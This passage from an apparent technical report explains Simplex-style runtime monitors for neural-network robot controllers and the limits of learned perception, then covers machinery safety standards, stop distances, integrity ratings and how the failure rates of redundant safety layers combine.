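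A monitor that used 1.4 metres as its limit would sometimes act too late. Suppose it checks the robot every 0.1 seconds. Just after a check, the network could command full acceleration, and the monitor would not respond until the next check. The network normally keeps to 2 metres per second, but a proof that is meant to hold for any main controller cannot assume this. The developers have to use the most that the motors can physically deliver, say 1 metre per second squared. The distance estimate may also be wrong, say by up to 0.3 metres. The full rule is that the network may stay in control only while the estimated distance is greater than

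vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)r + (v + aτ)²/2b + e,

where τ is the time between checks, a the greatest acceleration, r the reaction time and e the largest sensor error. The rule assumes that the monitor cuts the motors at once, so the robot coasts until the brakes engage.

| What the rule allows for | Distance needed at 2 metres per second |
|---|---|
| Braking only | 1.00 metres |
| Plus 0.2 seconds before the brakes engage | 1.40 metres |
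| Plus 0.1 seconds of full acceleration before the next check | 1.73 metres |
| Plus an estimate that is 0.3 metres too long | 2.03 metres |

The room the robot needs depends heavily on the time between checks. With a check every half-second, it would need 3.49 metres. The control network begins its own stop at 3.5 metres, so the monitor would interrupt almost every ordinary stop. The rule also assumes that the obstacle stands still, and the robot would need more room if somebody were walking towards it.

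Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, have put the general Simplex argument into a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. For a particular machine, the engineers then have to prove three things:

1. The machine starts in a safe state in which either the main controller may drive or the fallback can cope.
2. However the main controller behaves between checks, the machine stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the fallback can still cope.
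3. Once the fallback has taken over, the machine stays safe for as long as the fallback runs.

The NASA team applied this to a vehicle approaching a wall. They assumed nothing about the main controller except a limit on its acceleration. They report that working through the proof was crucial to finding the longest allowable time between checks.

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a later paper by the same team, covers a drone that follows another and slows down if it gets too close. The switching distance printed in the paper shrinks as the checks become less frequent, when it should grow. For a follower that closes at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, the formula adds 1 metre to the required gap for continuous checking and 0.75 metres for a check every half-second. But a follower that closes for half a second before it brakes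 needs an extra 2 metres. The paper may misprint a rule that is correct in the machine-checked file. Even so, an engineer who copied the printed rule into a drone's software could end up with an unsafe drone, even though the design had been proved.

### What each variant needs in advance

Researchers have developed several versions of Simplex. They differ mainly in how much the designers have to prove before the machine starts.

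| Variant | What the designers prove beforehand | What happens while the machine runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | The fallback is safe throughout the recoverable set, and the switching rule is correct | The monitor compares the next state with the set |
| Barrier-certificate Simplex | A barrier function shows that the fallback is safe | The monitor evaluates a formula that software derived from the barrier function |
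| Black-Box Simplex | The plan checker is correct, and the machine starts with one safe plan | The checker tests each new fallback plan and keeps the last safe one |
| Neural Simplex | The same as for the original | Software retrains the network while the fallback drives, then returns control to it |
| Command-correcting filter | From every state in the safe set, some available command keeps the machine in the set | The filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible |

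Finding a barrier function for a large network is difficult, but barrier-certificate Simplex needs one only for the fallback, which is much simpler. The method in *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* also works with an approximate model of the machine if the model's error has a known bound. In tests on simulated electricity microgrids with neural controllers, it switched to the fallback on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred, so the switching rule was not very cautious.

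Black-Box Simplex requires no proof about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which the fallback produces a complete plan at every step, beginning with the main controller's command and ending in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and the machine carries out the main controller's command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine continues with the last plan that passed. It therefore always has a safe plan to follow, even if the main controller and the fallback are both faulty.

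Mehmood and colleagues used this design to steer groups of simulated F-16s with neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided without the checker, but when it was used, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart. The checker still needs an accurate model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that such predictions can become more sensitive to noise over longer time horizons.

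In the original design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. A warehouse robot would then stand in the aisle until someone restarted it. If the monitor returned control as soon as the distance was acceptable, the robot might repeatedly start and brake. Neural Simplex returns control only when the machine is well inside the recoverable set, or when a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another switch soon. While the fallback is in control, the software retrains the network by simulating the commands the network would have given and penalising the dangerous ones.

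Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole in two ways and found that penalties were important. In one, a filter replaced each dangerous command with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the dangerous command. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the networks trained on replacements gave a dangerous command in every run, while those trained with penalties gave none. Balancing a pole is a simple task, but the result suggests that a network trained behind a filter may depend on it heavily.

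Retraining also invalidates any earlier proof about the network. The Simplex proof still holds, but a safety case that relied on both proofs would need a new one for the retrained network before that network regained control.

A command-correcting filter avoids the abrupt switch. For the warehouse robot, ignoring the reaction time and sensor error, the safe set consists of the states where 4d − v² is at least 0, with d as the distance ahead. The filter limits how quickly this margin may shrink. With one simple choice of limit, the rule at 2 metres per second becomes

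acceleration ≤ d − 3.

The filter prevents the robot from speeding up when it is 3 metres from an obstacle. At 2 metres the robot has to brake at 1 metre per second squared, and at 1 metre it has to brake fully. A Simplex monitor would let the network keep control for longer and then brake fully, which is harder on the machine and its load. However, the filter needs more computation, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback for when it cannot find an acceptable command.

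### The conditions attached to the proof

A Simplex proof shows that the machine stays safe if the monitor knows the state, the machine moves as the model predicts, each check finishes in time, the brakes work, and the fallback is safe. Engineers can satisfy most of these conditions with conventional methods, although each method has drawbacks.

If the machine's motion is uncertain, the designers can assume the worst case. If the rule must hold even when oil halves the robot's braking, the distance needed at 2 metres per second rises from 2.03 to 3.13 metres. In an ordinary stop, the robot is still at full speed 3.1 metres from the obstacle, so the monitor would intervene almost every time. The designers could instead restrict the operating domain to dry floors and accept that the proof does not cover a spill.

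*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a learned barrier function while the machine runs, and only for the states the machine could reach soon. This avoids checking the whole state space, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of variables grows. The paper also gives an exact condition for timing. If the machine needs h seconds to reach safety and the monitor observes it every ε seconds, each check has to look h + 2ε seconds ahead and finish in less than ε seconds. The warehouse robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, so with observations every 0.1 seconds the monitor would have to look 1.4 seconds ahead and finish in less than 0.1 seconds.

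A controller may also freeze and never return an answer. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit, after which a default command takes over, and separate hardware for each controller so that a crash in one does not affect the rest. A diagram that shows the controllers as separate does not prove that they are. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a safety case for a Simplex system has to examine shared sensors, power, processors, memory and communications. For the robot, it would also have to examine the brakes.

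Even a simple fallback can cause harm. F-16s have a system called Auto GCAS, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that if the navigation system had failed, the same manoeuvre could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not activate when it detects a failure in a subsystem it needs. Its designers ranked "do no harm" as the first requirement, "do not interfere" as the second and "prevent collisions" as the third. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off, which helps explain why avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions. The warehouse robot's fallback, full braking, could throw a badly stacked pallet onto the person it was meant to protect.

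### When the monitor has to recognise people

The hardest condition to meet is that the monitor has an accurate state. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can observe the state fully, and note that reconstructing it from partial observations is prone to error. For the warehouse robot, the rule allowed for an estimate that was 0.3 metres too long, but the perception network returned 12 metres when the technician was 4 metres away, an error of 8 metres. To cover that error, the monitor would have to require 9.73 metres of clear aisle at full speed, and the developers would have no reason to think that 8 metres was the worst possible error. To prove a bound, they would again face the problem of specifying which images contain a person.

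The Simplex proof holds no matter what the main controller does, but it does not cover arbitrary outputs from the perception network, on which the monitor also relies. According to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), systems that rely on learned perception often have no short list of numbers for a monitor to check, or need a special perception module to produce one.

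Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish monitors that depend on machine learning, as a self-driving car's usually do, from those that do not, such as one that keeps a drone within its permitted airspace. Engineers can thoroughly verify the program of a car's monitor, but as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

Adding more sensors does not necessarily solve this. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and never worked out her path. They say better ways of combining sensors now exist, but that nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

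*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) discusses several remedies. The most conventional is an emergency system with its own simple sensor, such as a radar that triggers a car's brakes. The paper considers strong assurance feasible for such a system within a narrow domain, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But the system may brake unnecessarily or cause a rear-end collision, and it does nothing about other hazards. One counter-argument is that accidents have many causes but only a few possible last-second responses, mainly braking and swerving, so a few simple systems might be enough.

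Another remedy is to put an intermediate safety system between the main controller and the emergency brakes. Suppose a car's main controller identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. An intermediate system with different perception could have treated the object as a possible hazard earlier and changed lanes. The intermediate system would use machine learning, so its assurance would be weak, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this is acceptable because the system only has to make emergency braking rarer.

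They also suggest having several emergency systems, each for a narrow set of conditions. A car might use radar and hard braking in traffic, but cameras without machine learning and gentler speed control on a highway. A selector would recognise the conditions and choose the matching system. The selector would also need assurance, although distinguishing a highway from a traffic jam is easier than recognising every pedestrian.

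Bloomfield and Rushby's longer-term proposal is to base perception on predictive processing, which many researchers believe resembles human perception. Most systems start from an image and infer which objects caused it. A predictive system keeps a model of its surroundings, predicts what its sensors should detect next, and investigates large differences. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the system might infer that an undetected white truck is hiding it. In the warehouse, a system that had tracked the technician through the gate might keep him in its model even after his overalls blended into the racking. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this approach to justify only modest confidence, so they would still keep a conventional emergency system.

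They compare eight ways to arrange perception, control and monitoring, and every arrangement they consider fully assured has a conventionally engineered backup. Other researchers are trying to extend Simplex to perception, as in *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026).

The warehouse robot has an easier task than a car. Its laser scanner cannot recognise a person, but it does not need to, because the robot can stop for anything that crosses the beam. This works as long as false alarms cause little disruption and stopping is safe. A car that braked hard for every plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it.

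### What a verified main network adds

The Simplex proof holds for any main controller, so a proof about the network does not strengthen that guarantee. A verified network can still reduce how often the monitor intervenes. Mehmood and colleagues prove that their checker never overrides the main controller if three conditions hold: every command leaves the machine in a state from which a safe plan exists, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the checker always accepts it. A proof about the network could help establish the first condition.

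The existing proof shows that the warehouse robot's network commands a stop at 3.5 metres. The monitor's limit is 2.03 metres, so with correct estimates and good brakes the monitor does not need to act during an ordinary stop. But if the network accelerated to 3 metres per second in a long, clear aisle, where the proof does not apply, the monitor's limit would rise to 3.63 metres and the monitor would brake before the network commanded a stop. The developers could prevent this by proving that the network never commands more than 2 metres per second and confirming that the drive follows the command.

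When the monitor intervenes less often, there is less hard braking and people are less tempted to disable it. The brakes and the fallback are also used less, so there are fewer chances for something to fail.

Proofs about a network matter more when the machine has no simple fallback. A walking robot may fall over if it stops, and an aircraft has to keep flying. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aircraft can sometimes circle in a safe area and that a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. But such a place may be too far away in an emergency, or other traffic may already be there. The recoverable set is then small, and a monitor that kept the machine inside it would stop the machine from doing much of its useful work. Outside the set, the main controller may be the only protection.

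The verified network could also be the fallback. The original Simplex design requires a fallback with a proof, and its argument allows that fallback to be a neural network. The proof would have to cover the whole closed loop, as Bak and Tran's does for a narrow range of aircraft speeds, and not just single outputs.

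## How guards, stops and backup sensors are rated

A proof about a monitor assumes that the brakes, switches and wires work, but these parts wear out, break and get bypassed. Engineers therefore choose safeguards according to an order of preference, position them using a formula, and rate them by how often they are likely to fail.

### Removing the hazard first

The draft revision of ISO 12100, the International Organization for Standardization's machinery standard, puts changes to the machine's design first, safeguards such as guards, scanners and emergency stops second, and warnings and training last. If designers remove a hazard, nobody's safety depends on a switch working or a person paying attention.

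The draft's design measures include making equipment more reliable, which gives people less reason to go near it, and moving maintenance points out of the danger zone. Either could have kept the technician out of the aisle. The designers could also halve the robot's top speed, which would cut its collision energy to a quarter but slow deliveries.

Warnings come last because they depend on people's behaviour. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guidance sheet from the German accident insurers, describes an experiment in which 20 people did assembly work beside a virtual robot arm with an invisible detection zone around it. They entered the zone less often when a warning area surrounded it than when it had floor markings or no marking. The number of intrusions varied greatly from person to person, and DGUV notes that some operators accept intrusions if they lose little production as a result.

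### What happens when an interlock fails

A fixed guard, such as a fence panel that people can remove only with a tool, has no electrical parts to fail. But the machine can't detect that somebody has left the panel off.

Designers usually wire an interlock's switch so that current flows only while the gate is shut, and the machine can move only while current flows. A broken wire therefore stops the machine. A short circuit is more dangerous because it lets current bypass the open switch. Designers can protect against this by fitting two switches on separate circuits and having the controller compare them.

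| Fault | Gate with one switch | Gate with two switches that the controller compares |
|---|---|---|
| A wire breaks | The robot stops | The robot stops |
| A short circuit bypasses one switch | The robot keeps moving when the gate opens | The other switch stops the robot, and the controller blocks a restart |
| The contacts of one switch weld together | The robot keeps moving, unless the gate's movement forces the contacts apart | The other switch stops the robot, and the controller blocks a restart |
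| Somebody tricks the switches with spare magnets | The robot keeps moving | The robot keeps moving |

Comparing the switches can fail when several gates share the same pair of circuits. If a short circuit disables one switch at gate A, opening that gate breaks only one circuit, so the controller stops the robot and registers a fault. If somebody then opens gate B, where both switches work, both circuits break together and a simple controller clears the fault. Gate A now depends on a single switch, with no fault registered. Engineers call this fault masking. The interlock standard ISO 14119, part of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) series, has one annex on evaluating fault masking and another on people's motives for defeating interlocks. Better wiring does little to prevent a deliberate bypass, so designers try to remove the reason for it, for example with a slow mode that lets technicians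 watch the machine with the gate open.

Guard locking adds a bolt that holds the gate shut until the machine has stopped. The warehouse gate has no bolt, and the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop from full speed. Someone who opened the gate and walked in at 1.6 metres per second would cover 1.92 metres in that time.

If a spring locks the bolt and power releases it, the gate stays locked in a power cut, which keeps people away from a machine that is still coasting but can trap someone inside. If power holds the bolt locked, the gate unlocks in a power cut, perhaps before the machine has stopped. ISO 14119 therefore covers manual releases for escape from inside and for emergencies, as well as an auxiliary release.

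The 2024 edition is also more specific about gates that people can walk through. According to Pilz (2025), a maker of safety equipment, a machine that might start unexpectedly needs a measure such as a manual reset or a device that detects people inside. The warehouse gate had a manual reset, but the technician's colleague pressed it without realising he was still in the aisle. A presence detector or a trapped-key system could have kept the robot stopped. In a trapped-key system, the technician takes a key into the aisle, and the robot cannot restart until the key is back in its lock.

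### Stop categories and the emergency stop

Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, summarises the stop categories in the electrical standard IEC 60204-1:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes power.
- Category 2 also brings the machine to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on afterwards.

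Category 0 suits the warehouse robot if springs apply its brakes when the power goes off. Category 2 is useful for a machine that has to hold position or restart quickly, but an emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

An emergency stop stays engaged until somebody releases it by hand, as Pilz's *Emergency stop halts a hazardous movement* explains. Otherwise the machine could start again as soon as the person who pressed the button let go.

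The emergency stop button is a poor substitute for an automatic safeguard like the scanner because it adds the time a person takes to react. If someone takes 1 second to notice the danger and press the button, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before its stop begins. It then needs its usual 1.4 metres to react and brake, for a total of 3.4 metres. It would hit a person 3 metres ahead at about 1.3 metres per second.

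In an early edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, ISO (1996) described the emergency stop as a backup and ruled out using it in place of safeguards. The 2015 edition also treats it as complementary to other measures, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015*. In the 1996 edition, ISO warned that people might confuse working portable stop devices with disconnected ones, a problem that also arises when a pendant's battery is flat.

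### How far away a sensor has to be

A light curtain is a set of light beams across an opening that stops the machine when something interrupts a beam. Unlike a fence, it does not hold anyone back, so the machine has to stop before the person reaches it. ISO 13855, also in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) series, sets the minimum distance between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula:

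S = (K × T) + D + Z

K is the person's speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a moving hand. T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. D (D<sub>DS</sub> in the standard) is how far part of the body can reach past the sensor before the sensor reacts. Z covers factors such as measurement error and declining brake performance.

DGUV works through the case of a robot arm that stops 0.3 seconds after a sensor detects someone. At walking speed, the person covers 480 millimetres in that time. If the sensor can detect objects 55 millimetres wide, only a forearm and hand can get through undetected, so D is 388 millimetres. DGUV adds 50 millimetres for position error and 55 for the size of the smallest detectable object:

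S = 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 millimetres.

A sensor that can detect only objects at least 70 millimetres wide could miss a whole arm, so D rises to 850 millimetres and S to 1,450. Increasing the minimum detectable width by 15 millimetres therefore moves the boundary back by almost half a metre.

The virtual-robot experiment supported the walking and hand speeds assumed in ISO 13855, but the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 900 millimetres while the arm stopped, compared with 480 millimetres at the assumed walking speed.

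A sensor can also miss a person if it is mounted too high. In a test described by DGUV, 41 of 43 school pupils aged 14 or over crawled under a detection zone 300 millimetres above the floor, but only one got under at 200 millimetres. The current standard limits the height to 200 millimetres for sensors that detect only a person's whole body, unless a risk assessment justifies up to 300. A scanner beam at 300 millimetres could pass over a technician lying flat to reach under a pallet.

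### Speed and separation monitoring

When the machine is moving towards the person, the formula also needs the machine's own travel. Pilz gives this extra term as

v₀T − (d/2)t² + (a/2)r²,

where v₀ is the starting speed, d the deceleration, t the braking time, a any acceleration before the machine responds, and r the control system's response time. For the warehouse robot at a steady 2 metres per second, it comes to 2 × 1.2 − 1 = 1.4 metres, the same stopping distance as before. A person walking towards the robot covers another 1.92 metres in those 1.2 seconds. The scanner would therefore have to detect the person at least 3.32 metres away, before any allowance for D and Z.

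The robot's scanner field reaches only 1.8 metres. It protected the technician because he was kneeling in one place. If he had been walking towards the robot, they would have collided about half a second after the scanner detected him, with the robot still moving at about 1.3 metres per second.

The designers could extend the field, but the robot is still at full speed 3.32 metres from an obstacle, so it would then trigger a protective stop during many ordinary stops.

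Speed and separation monitoring is a compromise in which a safety function measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or redirects the machine so that it can always stop in time. ISO 13855 calls this speed and separation control.

| Robot's speed | Distance a person walks while it stops | Robot's stopping distance | Separation needed, before D and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres per second | 0.72 metres | 0.16 metres | 0.88 metres |
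| 1 metre per second | 1.12 metres | 0.45 metres | 1.57 metres |
| 1.5 metres per second | 1.52 metres | 0.86 metres | 2.38 metres |
| 2 metres per second | 1.92 metres | 1.40 metres | 3.32 metres |

The 1.8-metre field would be long enough at 1 metre per second if D and Z together totalled less than 23 centimetres. A scanner with a longer range could let the robot travel at full speed in an empty aisle and slow down as someone approached.

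### What an integrity rating measures

All these distances hold only if the sensor and brakes respond when needed. An integrity rating limits how often they may fail to do so. The general standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs), with one measure for functions that act often and another for those that act no more than once a year.

| Rating | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent demands | Probability of failure per demand, for rare demands |
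|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |

A further level, SIL 4, covers the most demanding functions. The machinery standard ISO 13849 uses performance levels from a to e. Levels d and e have the same hourly limits as SIL 2 and SIL 3.

Suppose a protective stop has a single channel, meaning one chain of sensor, controller and brake. It develops dangerous faults that its self-checks miss at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, about one every 114 years. A technician tests it once a year, or every T = 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is zero, and by the next test this has risen to almost λT, or 0.0088. The average over the year is half of that:

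λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³.

The stop would therefore fail on about one demand in 230, which is within the SIL 2 range. Monthly tests would reduce this to about one in 2,700. Both figures assume that the test finds every fault and that someone repairs it immediately.

If people relied on the stop 20 times a day, a yearly test would hardly help, because someone would encounter a fault long before the technician did. Dangerous events would be about as frequent as faults, at 0.009 a year. This is why functions that act often have a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

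Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that automatic self-checks detect, weighted by how often each fault occurs. If the stop develops 10⁻⁵ dangerous faults per hour and the checks detect 90 per cent of them, 10⁻⁶ per hour go undetected, as in the example. Raising coverage to 99 per cent would cut the probability of failure per demand to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴.

A second channel can help more. If either channel can stop the robot and they fail independently, the average probability that both have failed is about (λT)²/3, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. A common-cause failure, such as wear in brakes that both channels use, would make the actual probability much higher.

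These calculations cover only random hardware faults. The failure rate excludes design errors, which the standards try to limit through development procedures. It also excludes cases where a perception network fails to detect a person while its computer works perfectly. Suppose the computer fails dangerously 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and the network misses one in every 1,000 people it encounters. With one encounter an hour, the network would miss people 10,000 times as often as the computer failed dangerously.

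### Voting among sensors

A machine with several sensors needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of missing a person in the aisle and a 1 per cent chance of reporting somebody in an empty one. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for stopping | Chance of missing a person | Chance of a false stop in an empty aisle |
|---|---|---|
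| One sensor decides | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Stopping when either of two sensors detects somebody misses the fewest people but causes the most false stops. On 500 runs a day down an empty aisle, it would cause about 10 false stops a day, while the two-of-three rule would cause about one a week. False stops are also a safety problem because, as DGUV warns, they give people a reason to tamper with the equipment.

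Two-of-three voting can fail dangerously when two of the sensors share a weakness. If the warehouse robot had two cameras and a laser scanner, both cameras might miss the technician's grey overalls against the grey racking. They would outvote the scanner, and the robot would hit him. It is better to let the scanner stop this robot on its own and accept more false stops.

### Learned perception in commercial safety functions

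In 2026, companies began to offer neural networks that detect people as part of a safety function. In June, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines computer hardware, software and inspection services. Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, is the first company to build parts of Halos into its own system for detecting people.

NVIDIA says the Halos computer has a separate safety processor that is "SIL 3 capable". Designers could use the processor in a safety function rated SIL 3, but the whole function would still have to meet the requirements for that rating. In NVIDIA's warehouse design, the networks that recognise people run elsewhere on the computer, and the safety processor acts on their results. The processor's rating therefore does not measure how reliably the system recognises people.

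NVIDIA's accounts of outside approval also differ. In its technical post, the company says assessments by two German certification companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, "confirm compliance" in both cars and robotics. It claims less in its press release (NVIDIA, 2026), where it says TÜV Rheinland is still inspecting the robotics hardware and software for "certification readiness", while TÜV SÜD had inspected the main chip and core software against a standard for cars. NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory accredited by the US board ANAB. Customers take the laboratory's certificate to an outside company, which decides on final certification.

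One NVIDIA design would let learned perception switch off conventional protection. A driverless forklift can stop repeatedly inside a trailer because its sensors register the walls as obstacles. To reduce these stops, NVIDIA's system monitors the loading area through external cameras and temporarily disables the forklift's onboard safety system when it detects nobody there. It restores protection when a worker enters or when a separate check finds poor camera conditions, such as steam or dim lighting. According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept. If the cameras miss a person, however, the forklift's own protection may be off. The check for poor conditions might not help, because a person in grey overalls can be hard to detect even in a clear image.

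Agility designed Digit 5, the robot it unveiled in September, to work near people without the barriers that earlier Digits needed, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a separate safety controller that makes the robot respond when somebody comes too close. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the company's technology chief would say only that the robot uses several kinds of vision-based sensor. He also said that Agility was still building the safety case.

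These claims describe a product that customers cannot yet use. Agility expects to offer early access in the first half of 2027, and the robot's human detection still needs third-party certification. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence that Digit 5 can detect people reliably.

Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT Robotics will provide a stop pendant and systems that give the robot information beyond what its own sensors detect. The pendant lets a person stop the robot, but that person also needs time to react.

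Mantis Robotics says in *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) that the testing firm SGS Fimko certified the arm for use without a fence, with every safety function at performance level d. Mantis credits "Physical AI" but describes the detection system as range-based, and the announcement does not make clear whether any certified function depends on a trained network. If none does, the certificate provides little evidence about learned perception.

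### Machines that cannot simply stop

A walking robot needs power to balance. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that these robots need safety rules for falls after a loss of power. An international standard for walking robots is in preparation.

The Digit 5 robot is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its top would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. It would probably buckle at the joints instead, but it could still injure somebody beside it. ISO 13855 does not cover falls under gravity, so its separation distances do not allow for this.

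A category 0 stop could therefore cause the injury it was supposed to prevent. A category 1 stop could make the robot sit down before cutting the power, while a category 2 stop could leave it standing and balancing. Digit 5 can move aside, stand still or sit, depending on where it detects a person. But sitting down safely requires working motors, a charged battery and balance software for the whole movement, and any of these might be what failed. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, finds that recent research on physical safety includes controllers that can cope with hardware failures and falls.

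In an aircraft, switching off a faulty control system may be as dangerous as leaving it on. Suppose each flight computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight. If two computers shut down whenever they disagree, the aircraft loses control about twice as often as with one computer, because a fault in either shuts down both. With three computers and a majority vote, two have to fail, which happens on about 3 flights in a million if the failures are independent. The vote protects only against faults in individual computers. If all three run the same neural network on the same sensor data, they will make the same mistake.

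## How the failure rates of layers combine

Flight computers that all run the same neural network are an extreme case of layers that fail together. Most layered machines are between that case and complete independence, and how much their layers depend on each other can change the calculated accident rate by a factor of thousands.

### Multiplying the layers

The figures in this example are invented. The warehouse robot runs continuously and issues a dangerous command 10⁻³ times per hour, or about once every six weeks. The scanner stop fails on 10⁻³ of demands. The developers have added a second sensor, a radar, whose stop fails on 10⁻² of demands. If the two stops fail independently, a dangerous command gets past both of them at a rate of

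10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or about once in 11,400 years.

But both stops use the same brakes. Suppose 5 per cent of the scanner stop's failures come from something that also disables the radar stop, such as a worn brake lining. When the scanner stop has failed, the radar stop then fails with a probability of

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06,

and the combined rate rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once in 1,900 years.

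| Assumption | Combined rate per hour |
|---|---|
| The two stops fail independently | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5% of the scanner stop's failures also disable the radar stop | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The same, with a radar stop that is ten times as reliable | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The original radar stop, with the shared part cut to 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

A better radar barely helps, because most of the remaining accidents involve the brakes. Better brake maintenance would help much more. As long as 5 per cent of the failures are shared, a second sensor can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of 20.

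### What the proof removes

Suppose the control network's errors cause 40 per cent of the dangerous commands, the perception network's errors cause the other 60 per cent, and the proof rules out all of the control network's errors. The last assumption is generous, since the proof covers only distance estimates up to 3.5 metres. The combined rate then falls by 40 per cent, from 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Further proofs about the control network could not lower the rate further, because every remaining dangerous command starts with a wrong distance estimate.

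The real reduction could be much smaller. The control network might make an error in front of a clearly visible person, whom the scanner and radar would easily detect. Perception errors are more likely when a person is hard to see, and some of those people will also be hard for the other sensors to detect. If the two stops were five times as likely to fail together after a perception error as after a control error, the proof would remove 40 per cent of the dangerous commands but prevent only 12 per cent of the accidents, because control errors would cause only that share of them.

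### Why separately built channels fail together

Shared brakes are an obvious common cause of failure, but channels with no parts in common can also fail together. Eckhardt and Lee explained this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) for programs that separate teams write to do the same job.

Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. If two teams work without any contact, both programs fail on that input with probability q². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

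E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q),

where E means the average and Var(q), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. The first term, E[q]², is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two failure rates. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise it is positive. Multiplication therefore almost always gives too low a figure.

The difference can be large. Suppose a person detector finds everyone in 99 per cent of scenes, but misses one in 10 people in the other 1 per cent. Overall, it misses one person in 1,000.

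| Separately developed detectors | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with 1% hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

Each extra detector still reduces the number of missed people, but by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. This is because it makes a difference only in the hard scenes, where it misses one person in 10 like the others.

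A majority vote can increase the miss rate on the hardest inputs. If three detectors each independently miss 60 per cent of the people in a type of scene, the majority misses 65 per cent. Eckhardt and Lee therefore give a condition under which several versions are better than one.

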